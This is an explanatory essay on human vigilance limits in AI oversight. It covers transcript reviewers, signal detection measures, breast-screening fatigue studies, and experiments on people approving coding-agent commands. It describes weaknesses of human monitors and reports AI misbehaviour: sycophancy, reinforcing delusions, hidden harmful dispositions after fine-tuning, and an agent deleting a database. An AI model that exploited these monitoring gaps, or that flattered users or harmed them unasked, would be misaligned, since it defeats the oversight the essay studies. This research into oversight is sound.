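# Human vigilance limits when monitoring gradual change in AI behaviour

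## What transcript reviewers do and how they can miss a change

Psychologists define vigilance as the ability to keep watching for infrequent events over a long period. Experiments since the 1940s have found that people detect fewer of these events as a session goes on, a decline that researchers call the vigilance decrement.

Companies that run AI systems, and the institutes and academics who check on them, now have people review transcripts, the written records of an AI system's conversations or its actions on a task. Reviewers mark the transcripts that show a problem. Their employers often also expect them to notice when the system's behaviour gets worse.

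A reviewer can mark transcripts conscientiously for months and still fail to notice a change in the system's behaviour. Three different changes can look exactly alike in a log of flags per week. The system may come to behave differently under comparable conditions (model drift), the reviewer may come to judge the same material differently (reviewer drift), or the conversations in the queue may change because new users arrive or someone alters the sampling.

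### From a pile of transcripts to a weekly rate

Reviewers of chatbot transcripts read mostly dialogue. An agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as a web browser, leaves a messier record. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists tool calls, error messages, file operations and sometimes the model's written reasoning among the contents of such records. Even a small task can produce a lot to read. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes five cooperating agents that answered one question about the birthplaces of US presidents and produced 90 messages totalling 7,230 words.

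Reviewers don't read every transcript, so someone has to choose which ones they read. Dubois and colleagues allow for random samples but also recommend deliberately selecting transcripts of different lengths, runs that hit a limit, and suspiciously quick successes. If mental health crises make up 5% of conversations and matter a great deal, they would sample those conversations at a higher rate. For some long transcripts, they suggest reading only the beginning and end, or about five turns either side of a moment of interest. Often a model, called an AI grader, scores transcripts before a person reviews them. OpenAI uses AI judges to look for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, and has found these roughly twice as likely to contain violations of its Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour.

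Selecting transcripts that are likely to contain problems is a sensible way to find them. But the share of bad transcripts in the sample then does not match the share in all traffic, and a new selection rule will change the weekly figure even if the AI system stays the same.

Reading transcripts is slow and fairly clerical. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes the routine for customer-service calls. The reviewer reads the whole exchange before scoring any of it, alongside a typed version and an ideal version of the same conversation. The reviewer then looks for places where the agent left the expected path, counts the turns it needed to recover from each error, and checks whether the customer got what they wanted. If the call ended with a human agent, the reviewer tries to work out why. Real calls have no ideal version, so reviewers lose the easiest comparison.

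Other schemes require finer judgements. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had a simulated user talk with ChatGPT for 20 turns at a time about topics such as conspiracies and manic ideas. Research assistants checked every reply for four harmful behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions, harmful advice) and four helpful ones, such as pushing back or referring the user to outside help, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. Two assistants graded each of 1,120 replies. Their scores for individual behaviours correlated at 0.41 overall, 0.68 for referrals to help and 0.09 for harmful advice. More training and fewer overlapping categories would probably raise agreement, as the researchers say. But two people can disagree this much when applying the same rubric to the same text, even before their standards have had months to shift.

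At the end of the week, someone calculates the share of the transcripts read that were flagged. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call work on such aggregates systemic oversight and distinguish it from real-time oversight, in which a person can halt or override a single output before it does harm. Unlike someone approving an agent's actions live, a transcript reviewer reads too late to stop anything in the transcript. The reviewer's work can lead the developer to retrain or reconfigure the system, and for that purpose the trend matters at least as much as any one case.

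### Why behaviour changes after release

Providers update models without renaming them, and businesses fine-tune them, which means training them further on material for a particular job. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that either step changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so it can also change behaviour well outside the task that prompted it. In one earlier experiment that Kaplan reviews, training a model to write insecure code made it give hostile answers to unrelated questions.

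Kaplan fine-tuned two open models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. In the model that answered directly, behaviour worsened as the harmful share grew. In the model that reasoned before answering, the answers looked no different from those of a model trained on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same model's behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. So a tendency can build up gradually with little for a transcript reviewer to see, then appear all at once when an operator shortens the reasoning to save money. The experiment used small models and deliberate contamination, and nobody has shown how often this happens in commercial systems.

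Operators can also change a model's behaviour without changing its parameters, by rewriting the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation), adjusting how long the model reasons, or connecting new tools. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, cite evaluations in which tool errors accounted for more than half of failed tasks. A broken tool connection could fill a week's review queue with poor transcripts even if the model hasn't changed.

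Users also change what they use a model for. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. The topic of a conversation can greatly affect how a model behaves. When Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues tested GPT-4o through the ordinary chat window, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour in all five conversations about conspiracies, whereas helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour in three of the five that began with signs of mania or psychosis. Five conversations per topic is a very small sample, but if more conversations about conspiracies entered the review queue, reviewers would probably flag more transcripts even if the model had not changed.

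### Three documented changes

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o changed the model's behaviour abruptly. The company finished rolling it out on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday user feedback and internal signals showed that the model had become markedly sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday. The company said that several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had each looked beneficial alone but combined badly.

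Before launch, automated evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small share of users, but no deployment test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. This was a vague impression with no measurement behind it, and the company gave more weight to the positive test results and launched anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, got worse in a less tidy way in March and April 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the cause was three separate steps:

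- On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26 it introduced a bug that, once a session had sat idle for an hour, discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn. It fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16 it added an instruction to keep replies short, which hurt coding quality. It withdrew the instruction on April 20.

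Each step affected different users on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Users noticed first, and Anthropic began investigating in early March. It had trouble distinguishing the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and at first neither staff use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. By mid-April, Fortune (2026) was describing anger that could erode goodwill toward the company, and it reported that the head of Claude Code had pointed to two deliberate changes in how much the model reasoned. Only a wider set of evaluations, run later, showed that the instruction about length had lowered one score by 3%.

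In the remaining case, researchers found the change without a user complaint, by running the same test twice. In early October 2025, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues reran 14 opening prompts that another project had run on ChatGPT-5 in mid-August, using the same programming interface and model name. In August the model had shown about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October the balance had reversed by a similar factor. An AI grader produced both sets of scores, but a change in the grader probably doesn't explain the reversal, because GPT-4o's scores on the same prompts had hardly moved. The assistants who graded October's conversations by hand also found more helpful than harmful behaviour, though by 5.05 to 1.95 on their scale, much less than ten to one. The direction of the change therefore seems secure, but its size is less certain.

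Two snapshots are not enough to tell whether ChatGPT-5 changed suddenly or gradually. There are therefore few documented cases of gradual change in deployed systems. GPT-4o changed in a single step, and Claude Code changed in several steps that looked gradual from outside. The best evidence for gradual change is experimental and comes from Kaplan's doses. Reviewers also can't assume that change over longer periods will keep going in one direction. *DelusionEval* (2026), which compares successive GPT models, found delusional content in 32.3% of GPT-4-turbo's results, around 50% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and 15.6% for GPT-5.4.

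### Less able, or less willing to flag?

If the weekly flag rate falls, signal detection theory, a framework from the study of the senses, can help examine what the reviewers contributed to the fall. In this framework, each transcript gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of a problem, and the reviewer flags it if that evidence exceeds a threshold. Transcripts with problems give more evidence on average than harmless ones, but some harmless transcripts give more evidence than some with problems.

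Two rates describe the outcome. The hit rate H is the share of problem transcripts that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless transcripts that the reviewer flags. If both distributions are normal and equally wide, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages: how well the reviewer tells bad transcripts from harmless ones. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the reviewer demands, and a higher value means fewer flags.

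A hypothetical reviewer at first catches 80% of problems and wrongly flags 10% of harmless transcripts. Some weeks later, the reviewer catches only 66% of problems. We can't tell whether the reviewer has become worse at the job without knowing whether the rate of false alarms also changed.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
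| Later, if more reluctant to flag | 66% | 4.4% | 2.12 | 0.65 |
| Later, if less able to discriminate | 66% | 19.7% | 1.26 | 0.22 |

If false alarms fall to 4.4%, sensitivity (d′) is 0.41 + 1.71 = 2.12, so the reviewer discriminates as well as before but has become more reluctant to flag. If false alarms instead rise to about 20%, the reviewer's criterion is unchanged and their ability to discriminate has fallen. A reminder about where the line lies might help a reluctant reviewer but do little for one who has become less able to see the difference.

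Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, argue that much vigilance research has blurred the distinction between lost sensitivity and a stricter criterion by reporting detection rates alone. They add that when false alarms start near zero, they have almost no room to fall, so a stricter criterion looks the same as lost sensitivity. This makes it hard to tell why careful reviewers with very few false alarms are missing changes.

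The weekly log is an even poorer guide, because it contains only flags. Suppose prevalence, the share of transcripts with a real problem, is 2%. In 1,000 transcripts, the reviewer at the start flags 114, made up of 16 of the 20 bad ones and 98 harmless ones. After becoming reluctant to flag, the same reviewer flags about 56, made up of 13 bad ones and 43 harmless ones. The flag rate has halved, although the AI system has not changed. If the system then deteriorates until prevalence is 4%, the reluctant reviewer flags about 69 transcripts, which still looks like a large improvement on the chart. Prevalence would have to rise above 11%, nearly six times its old level, before the total returned to 114.

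Rechecking each flag would remove the false alarms but would not reveal the misses, because ordinary transcripts aren't labelled to show which ones contain violations, and labelling them takes a lot of work. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) estimated what share of violations an automated scanner caught. The researchers gave human graders a target of 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, because a random sample would have contained so few violations. They still had difficulty reaching 100 confirmed cases, and their estimates of the scanner's hit rate remained imprecise.

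A single d′ can also hide differences in how well a reviewer detects each kind of problem. A reviewer may be excellent at spotting a missing referral to a crisis line but poor at spotting bad advice, as the uneven agreement between the ChatGPT graders suggests. Where there is enough data, it makes sense to calculate H and F separately for each kind of problem.

### Finding a bad transcript and noticing a changed norm

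For some failures, finding a single instance is enough. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that deletes a database. Such events are rare and easy to confirm once found, so the review should above all avoid misses. If one transcript in 1,000 contains a deletion, a random sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including any. Targeted searches and AI graders are therefore more useful here than random reading.

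Reviewers can miss a gradual rise in sycophancy because each transcript may be tolerable by itself. In the audit by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, ChatGPT-5 in the chat window averaged 0.78 per turn on the graders' sycophancy scale, so mild flattery was close to normal. A reviewer who read a transcript scoring 0.98 would have no particular reason to flag it. The rise would show in the average, and to notice it the reviewer has to compare this month's transcripts with ones from months ago that are no longer on the screen.

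A random sample can detect this kind of change fairly well. If transcripts in real traffic varied as much as those in the audit, and the average score rose from 0.78 to 0.98, random samples of 200 from before and after the rise would differ by about three standard errors, which is enough to distinguish the rise from chance. A sample enriched with suspicious cases could miss the same rise or show one that hadn't happened, depending on the selection rule. But the calculation assumes that reviewers score both samples by the same standard, and this assumption fails if a reviewer has slowly got used to flattery.

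A team that is good at catching incidents can therefore still miss drift. Its reviewers may catch every deleted database without noticing that the system's ordinary tone is shifting, and a manager can't see this problem from their record of catches.

### Hours, weeks and changes of staff

Within a single session, reviewers can be expected to miss more problems as they go on, passing over one in the fortieth transcript that they would have caught in the first. If sessions stay the same length and transcripts arrive in random order, these misses lower each week's rate of detected problems by about the same amount, so they need not look like a change in the AI system's behaviour. But longer shifts would lead reviewers to catch a smaller share of problems, and the system could appear to improve in the week those shifts began.

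Over several weeks, the more likely failure is that the reviewer's standard shifts. The reviewer comes to treat recent transcripts as normal, and each new one differs very little from the last. If the system deteriorates while the reviewer grows more tolerant, the flag rate can stay level. Rest might not help, because a fully alert reviewer can still be comparing transcripts with the wrong baseline.

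Replacing reviewers can shift the flag rate suddenly, because new reviewers bring their own criterion and learn what is normal from the system as it behaves when they arrive. In the invented example, replacing someone whose c is 0.22 with someone equally able whose c is 0.65 would immediately halve the flag rate. A successful model update might do the same. If the developer ships an update in the same week, no one can separate the two effects using the flag counts alone. The people who remember how the system used to behave may also have left.

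## How detection changes during a reading session

### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators missed submarines, and how long their shifts should be. In the laboratory he replaced the radar screen with a six-inch pointer that moved the same distance round a plain white surface every second, as Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, and participants had to report each skip.

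In a study Mackworth published in 1948, people kept watch for one or two hours. Detection dropped sharply within about half an hour and stayed low for the rest of the watch. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that curves like this describe groups. Individual results rarely follow them closely, so half an hour is a poor guide to when a particular person will start to miss things.

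Participants who took a half-hour break after the first half hour recovered fully, and feedback on how well they were doing reduced or removed the decline. In another version, participants also had to listen for instructions by phone while they watched. This made them worse at the clock task overall, but their detection rose sharply when the only message arrived after an hour.

Telling people in advance to be alert did nothing. Mackworth gave another group a second display with an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour, and told them to expect more signals then, but they did no better. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, conclude that urging people to be attentive had no effect. But the phone message, which did help, also urged people to try harder. Unlike the briefing, it interrupted the watch, and we can't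 tell from the experiment whether the interruption or the encouragement helped. A supervisor's reminder at the start of the day to read carefully is more like the briefing than the phone call.

### A stricter criterion or a loss of sensitivity?

Early researchers mostly counted detections, so they couldn't tell a loss of sensitivity (d′) from a stricter criterion (c).

The psychologist Donald Broadbent told a symposium in 1961 that he strongly suspected that people's criterion for reporting a signal, rather than their sensitivity to it (d′), changed during a watch. He and Margaret Gregory published their evidence in 1963. They found that d′ held steady, although Klein and Feltmate note that detections had not declined in that study. In the same year, Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor reported that d′ fell during the watch when participants monitored a clock hand that moved smoothly and sometimes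 paused for an instant. Broadbent and Gregory tried again in 1965 with a light that flashed every 3.5 seconds and was occasionally a little brighter. Participants judged every flash and said how sure they were, and d′ again held steady.

Jane Mackworth's 1965 paper, *Decision Interval and Signal Detectability in a Vigilance Task*, supports the case for lost sensitivity. Housewives watched a clock hand on a television monitor for an hour, during which it paused 180 times. In one group, detections fell from 72% in the first ten minutes to 59% in the last ten. False alarms fell only slightly, from 0.18% to 0.16% of the quarter-second intervals in which one could have occurred. If only the criterion had changed, a drop in detections of that size should have cut false alarms to about 0.05%.

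The argument depends on a few button presses, because those percentages correspond to about four false alarms per person in ten minutes, where a pure change of criterion predicts about one. It also depends on how many chances for a false alarm a smoothly moving clock hand offers, which is partly a matter of definition. Mackworth recalculated the figures with five-second intervals instead of quarter-second ones and found the same 0.4 fall in d′, so at least the definition wasn't producing the effect.

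#### How fast the events come

Sensitivity may fall only in some tasks, which would reconcile the results. In another of Jane Mackworth's experiments, which used flashes of light, d′ fell when events came quickly but not when they came slowly. In this literature, an event is anything the watcher has to judge, whether or not it is a target.

In 1979, Raja Parasuraman added reliance on memory as a further condition for a decline in sensitivity. In one task, each event was a burst of noise and the target was a tone hidden inside it, so each burst contained all the information listeners needed. In the other, each event was a tone and the target was a slightly louder one, so listeners had to compare each tone with their memory of the usual loudness. Sensitivity fell only in the memory task, and only at 30 events a minute, not at 15. Hits and false alarms both declined in both tasks at both rates,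 which is what a stricter criterion produces.

Later evidence contradicted this rule. In 1995, Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity had declined in the great majority of them, with a fairly large average effect size of 0.71. Only four conditions combined slow events with letters, digits or other symbols, as reading transcripts does, and four are too few to support a forecast about reading long conversations. The effect was zero in the one that required no comparison with memory and averaged 0.78 in the three that did.

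#### People who stop attending

Another possibility is that people stop paying attention for stretches of the watch. They look away, doze or think about something else. Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett proposed this in 1963, and it creates a problem for signal detection measures.

Suppose the hypothetical reviewer from earlier, who catches 80% of problems and wrongly flags 10% of harmless transcripts, looks at a fifth of the transcripts without taking in the text and flags none of those. The hit rate drops to 64% and the false-alarm rate to 8%. The usual formulas then give a d′ of 1.76 instead of 2.12 and a c of 0.52 instead of 0.22. The reviewer seems to have become less able to spot problems and more reluctant to flag transcripts, although neither is true while the reviewer is actually reading.

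Newer methods can partly separate these effects by varying how strong the signal is, because a person with a strict criterion will still catch an obvious target, while a person who isn't attending will miss it. Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani used this approach in 2021 and found evidence of lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. Another team applied it to a larger set of data and found evidence of more lapses but not of lower sensitivity.

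#### Where the dispute stands

In 2016, David Thomson and colleagues challenged the idea that observers lose sensitivity. They argued that many modern tasks produce too few false alarms to distinguish a loss of sensitivity from a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. Skinner and Giesbrecht describe the same problem.

Thomson's group tested this with words. Participants had to respond whenever a word named a four-legged creature. For one group, some of the other words named creatures without four legs, which are easy to confuse with targets and so produce more false alarms. Across all the words, sensitivity appeared to decline over the session. When the researchers compared the targets with only the confusable creatures, that decline vanished, but participants' criterion for responding still became stricter. This is probably the closest laboratory task in this dispute to transcript review,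 because people had to judge meaning rather than brightness or loudness, though it still differs greatly from reading a conversation.

Critics replied that Thomson's group had ignored large parts of the older literature, and Klein and Feltmate agree. They accept that few false alarms or periods of inattention can make sensitivity seem to fall when it hasn't, but they don't think this justifies ruling out a real loss in every task. They want researchers to repeat the older work of sorting tasks into types, using methods that avoid these artefacts. So the stricter criterion is well established, and a real loss of sensitivity probably occurs in some tasks, though it isn't clear which.

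### Why performance might fall

Signal detection theory describes the decline without explaining it. Hemmerich and colleagues review several explanations, which predict different things about a reviewer's day.

One view is that monitoring uses up a limited supply of mental resources. If so, performance should fall faster on difficult tasks and in people who have slept badly, and it should recover with rest. Experiments support all of these predictions. Mackworth's phone call is harder to explain, since a call shouldn't restore a used-up supply. One proposed explanation is that the brain keeps a reserve of sugar and draws on it only when the task seems worth the effort, but researchers haven't established that this reserve plays any part in the decline.

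Other researchers think monitoring is too dull rather than too hard, so attention drifts to unrelated thoughts. People do report more of these thoughts as a session goes on, and they tend to perform better when the task is more varied or engaging.

In a motivational account, the decline is a choice, though not necessarily a conscious one. People keep weighing the value of continuing against whatever else they could be doing or thinking about. If so, rewards and a sense of purpose should help. Rewards do help, but the benefit was brief in the experiment that Hemmerich and colleagues cite. Thomson and colleagues had earlier combined parts of these accounts. They proposed that resources stay constant while control over them weakens, partly because people learn that a target is unlikely to appear.

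If detection declines because mental resources run out, the risk is greatest when reviewers read long, tangled agent transcripts late in the day. If it declines because their minds wander, the risk is greatest in repetitive work, such as the fortieth nearly identical customer-service chat. If motivation is the cause, the main concern is reviewers who never hear what happened after they flagged something. These explanations can also lead to opposite advice. A more demanding scoring scheme should tire reviewers if depleted resources are the problem, but might keep them engaged if boredom is. One experiment found that performance declined at low and high mental load and held up in between, but later work has not always reproduced this.

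Peter Hancock has argued that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where an experimenter makes people watch something they don't care about. Hemmerich and colleagues disagree, citing studies of automated driving and military surveillance in which people also got worse over time. Hancock's argument is still an important reason to look at people doing their real jobs, especially jobs in which they read one item after another and decide what to flag.

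### Mammogram readers at work

Breast screening provides the best evidence of this kind. Specialists called readers look at X-ray images of women who mostly don't have cancer and decide whom to recall for further tests. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed a year of screening at 46 English centres, with 1,069,566 women and 360 readers. The computer system recorded the time of every decision, so the researchers could count how many cases a reader had examined since the last break, which they defined as at least 20 minutes without a decision. They also knew which women had developed symptoms of a missed cancer within the next three years.

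Readers recalled 4.66% of women at the start of a session, 3.99% by the 40th case, 3.69% by the 100th and 3.24% by the 200th. Their average time per case fell from 73.7 seconds to 55.1. The researchers found no significant fall in cancer detection, but readers recalled fewer healthy women unnecessarily. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the first and last recall rates would amount to 28,400 unnecessary recalls.

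Differences between the women, or between readers who like long sessions and those who don't, do not seem to explain this pattern. Recall rates fell in the same way when one reader in each pair took the cases in reverse order, and when the researchers compared only sessions of similar length.

The finding about cancers is less certain than it sounds. The odds of detecting a cancer changed by an estimated factor of 0.998 for every five further cases (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, that compounds to a fall of about 8% in the odds, with an interval from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 3%. The study therefore rules out a steep decline like the one in Mackworth's clock test, but not a modest one.

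Norwegian data do show a modest decline in detection over a batch. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, examined almost three million readings by 148 radiologists, covering 610,104 women. Correctly flagged cancers fell from 4.0 per 1,000 readings at the tenth case of a batch to 3.6 at the 200th. The table gives the study's adjusted estimates of the share of cancers caught and the share of healthy women wrongly flagged, and the d′ and c calculated from them.

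| Position in batch | Cancers caught | Healthy women flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 100th | 86.9% | 4.5% | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| 200th | 84.8% | 3.8% | 2.80 | 0.37 |

The radiologists' sensitivity hardly changed, and they seem to have discriminated about as well at the 200th case as at the tenth. But their criterion rose steadily, meaning they required more evidence before flagging anything. They also read faster, with the median time falling from 35 seconds at the tenth case to 23 at the 150th, but the researchers estimated that this accounted for only 17% of the fall in correctly flagged cancers.

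The Norwegian study has some weaknesses. It counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had flagged it, so it left out every cancer that both missed. Radiologists also sometimes heard about suspicious cases from colleagues and read those first. The researchers excluded the first three cases of each batch from their models for this reason, but this may not have removed the effect entirely.

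The two countries' results are more consistent than they first appear. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in both became stricter, but that this reduced cancer detection less in England because the English readers began by recalling women with very slight signs of disease. When lenient readers become stricter, they mostly stop recalling healthy women, whereas readers who are already fairly strict stop recalling more of the women who have cancer. The researchers admit that differences between the two populations complicate the comparison, but their explanation is sensible.

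#### What breaks did

Readers recalled more women again after a break, though a short break only partly restored the rate. In the first session after at least eight hours away, English readers' recall rate fell from about 5% at the start to 3.5% by the 200th case. Across all sessions that followed a break of at least 20 minutes, it fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. Reading times also reset only partly after short breaks. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), an earlier study at one English centre, found that seven readers recalled more women in the first ten cases after a break of over an hour than in the next ten.

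A break restored lost detections on Mackworth's clock, but in English screening false alarms rose again after a break, with no measurable gain in cancers found. The screening researchers concluded that readers should be free to work through long sessions without interruption. However, these breaks were not necessarily rest, because the computer recorded only that nobody had entered a decision. The reader may have been drinking coffee or treating patients.

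#### Longer batches and longer days

Other medical evidence is less reassuring. In *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, Jones, Marshall and colleagues (2024) had 43 mammogram readers assess 125 breast MRI scans and showed them the correct answer after each one. Agreement with the correct answers tended to worsen when readers did more than 50 scans in a batch. The readers chose their own batch sizes, and nearly half of the scans showed cancer, so the conditions were very different from normal screening. Here too, though, experts read images that stayed in view and set their own pace, yet their accuracy seems to have suffered in long batches, even with constant feedback.

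Fatigue over a whole shift may also differ from what happens within a session. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) describes a study of trainee radiologists on shifts of more than ten hours. Major discrepancies between their first reports and the final ones occurred in 2% of cases from the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier. The English results may not apply to shifts that long, because they cover sessions of up to 200 cases, which took most readers a few hours.

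### What to expect from transcript reviewers

Several features of transcript review make a steep decline less likely. A transcript stays on the screen until the reviewer has finished, whereas a skip of Mackworth's pointer was over in a second. Broadbent concluded by 1971 that detection doesn't decline when signals last. Reviewers also usually set their own pace, as mammogram readers do, and people perform better in laboratory tasks when they control the speed. Reviewers judge at most one transcript every minute or so, far below the 24 or more events a minute at which earlier researchers expected sensitivity to fall.

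An expert can sometimes tell within a quarter of a second that a mammogram contains something abnormal, and then search the suspicious area, but nobody can take in a conversation that quickly. The record of five cooperating agents described earlier ran to 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute. The harmful sentence stays on the page, but a reviewer who skims past it while distracted is unlikely to go back, so for that reviewer it is as brief as the skip of the pointer. A single long transcript can therefore be a vigilance task in its own right, and lapses may matter more in transcript review than in breast screening.

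Reviewers also rely on memory. To decide whether a reply is too flattering, they have to compare it with their idea of an acceptable reply, much as Parasuraman's listeners compared each tone with the usual loudness. If reviewers rarely learn whether their judgements were right, they also lack the feedback that helped Mackworth's participants. Having to understand what they read may keep reviewers attentive during an unusual conversation, but it may also tire them, and it does little to relieve the boredom of reading the same refund request repeatedly.

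The evidence makes a stricter criterion the most likely change within a session. It appears in nearly every kind of vigilance task, including those in which d′ holds steady. It also appeared when people judged the meaning of words, and it best explains what professional readers did in two national screening programmes. Lapses of attention are the next most likely change, particularly in long transcripts. Readers may also become less able to tell good behaviour from bad, but the evidence for this comes mainly from tasks with fast, brief signals. These predictions are based on other kinds of work, and a team could test them by checking how its own flag rate changes with the number of transcripts read since the last break.

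A stricter criterion mostly affects doubtful cases. Suppose the hypothetical reviewer who catches 80% of problems becomes stricter by as much as the Norwegian radiologists did between the tenth case and the 200th, a rise in c of about 0.16. The reviewer would still flag a blatant problem 98% of the time, down from 99%, but would flag a borderline one 44% of the time, down from 50%. If 2% of transcripts contain a problem, the number of flags per 1,000 transcripts would fall from 114 to about 88, and nearly all of the lost flags would be false alarms.

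Reviewers let borderline cases through late in a session. This makes a slow rise in sycophancy harder to catch, because most of the early cases are borderline. A team looking for deleted databases would benefit, because its reviewers would waste less time and miss almost nothing.

A team that looks for this effect in its own records needs to check how the queue is sorted, because a falling flag rate is evidence about the reviewer only when the order of the transcripts is unrelated to how bad they are. If an AI grader puts the most suspicious transcripts at the top, reviewers will flag less and less as they work down the list, however alert they are. The Norwegian radiologists had a similar problem. Colleagues' warnings had concentrated the suspicious images in the first three cases of a batch, where the radiologists correctly flagged 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings, compared with 3.8 after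 the 66th case.

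## What has been measured in people who oversee AI agents

Most measurements of people overseeing AI agents come from programming. A coding agent such as Claude Code edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. In its manual mode, it asks the user to approve or reject many of these steps before it takes them. Researchers can record each decision and can also insert a command they know to be dangerous.

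### One dangerous command per person

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large experiment of this kind. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

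Of 1,053 testers shown a dangerous command, 143 (13.6%) blocked it. An automated classifier, an AI model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

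The testers added almost nothing to what the classifier caught, blocking only six of the 116 commands it let through. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Chance is unlikely to explain it, because even if the late group had only 100 testers, a true rate of 17% would hardly ever produce a result as low as 5%. Selection is a bigger worry. Testers who approve everything without reading get through prompts fastest, so more of them will reach a fiftieth prompt. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to make the swap. If it did so after a set number of minutes, the late group would contain too many careless people. The comparison would be fair if Anthropic picked the prompt's position at random beforehand and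 few testers stopped early.

It also doesn't report how often testers blocked harmless commands, so nobody can calculate d′ or c. If a stricter criterion caused the whole fall, c would have risen by about 0.69, more than four times the rise among the Norwegian radiologists over 200 mammograms. But the fall would be the same if about 70% of the testers who read the early prompts had later stopped reading. Such lapses seem at least as plausible, because the commands were clearly dangerous and a stricter criterion mostly affects doubtful ones.

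Anthropic published the experiment to justify making its classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them quicker to approve the command than someone whose files were at risk. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, and most of them still let the command through.

Approving commands also differs from reviewing transcripts. The tester is interrupted while trying to code, whereas the reviewer's main task is reading, and the reviewer also sees what happened before and after each action. So 13.6% is a poor estimate of a transcript reviewer's hit rate. The fall over the session is more likely to apply to transcript reviewers, at least in direction, because both jobs involve spotting rare bad items among long runs of harmless ones.

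### Commands and plans

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Neither number shows carelessness by itself, since most commands are safe and even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them. Measuring how many approvals are reflexive requires a planted danger, as in the experiment.

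Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before starting work, thirteen times the rate for single commands. A plan arrives once and usually contains choices that the user cares about. Permission prompts can arrive by the hundred in the middle of a project, and each contains a technical detail whose importance may be hard to judge on its own.

However, users may reject a plan because they have changed their mind or prefer another method, not because they have spotted a danger. Anthropic reports no comparable experiment with a dangerous plan. The figures show that people engage more with plans, but whether they would catch more problems in them is still unknown.

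The comparison suggests asking transcript reviewers for fewer, larger judgements. A reviewer who has to tick a box beside every action in an agent's record is in much the same position as a user facing permission prompts, and might think more carefully about a single verdict on each stage of the task. But the reviewer would need to base that verdict on what the agent did, because an agent can depart from a sensible plan.

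Anthropic also compared manual approval with the classifier in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the classifier sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, probably for different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the harm. The company still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to live systems, but the results from its own testers give little reason to think that a permission prompt will lead people to do so.

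### Complacency and fatigue

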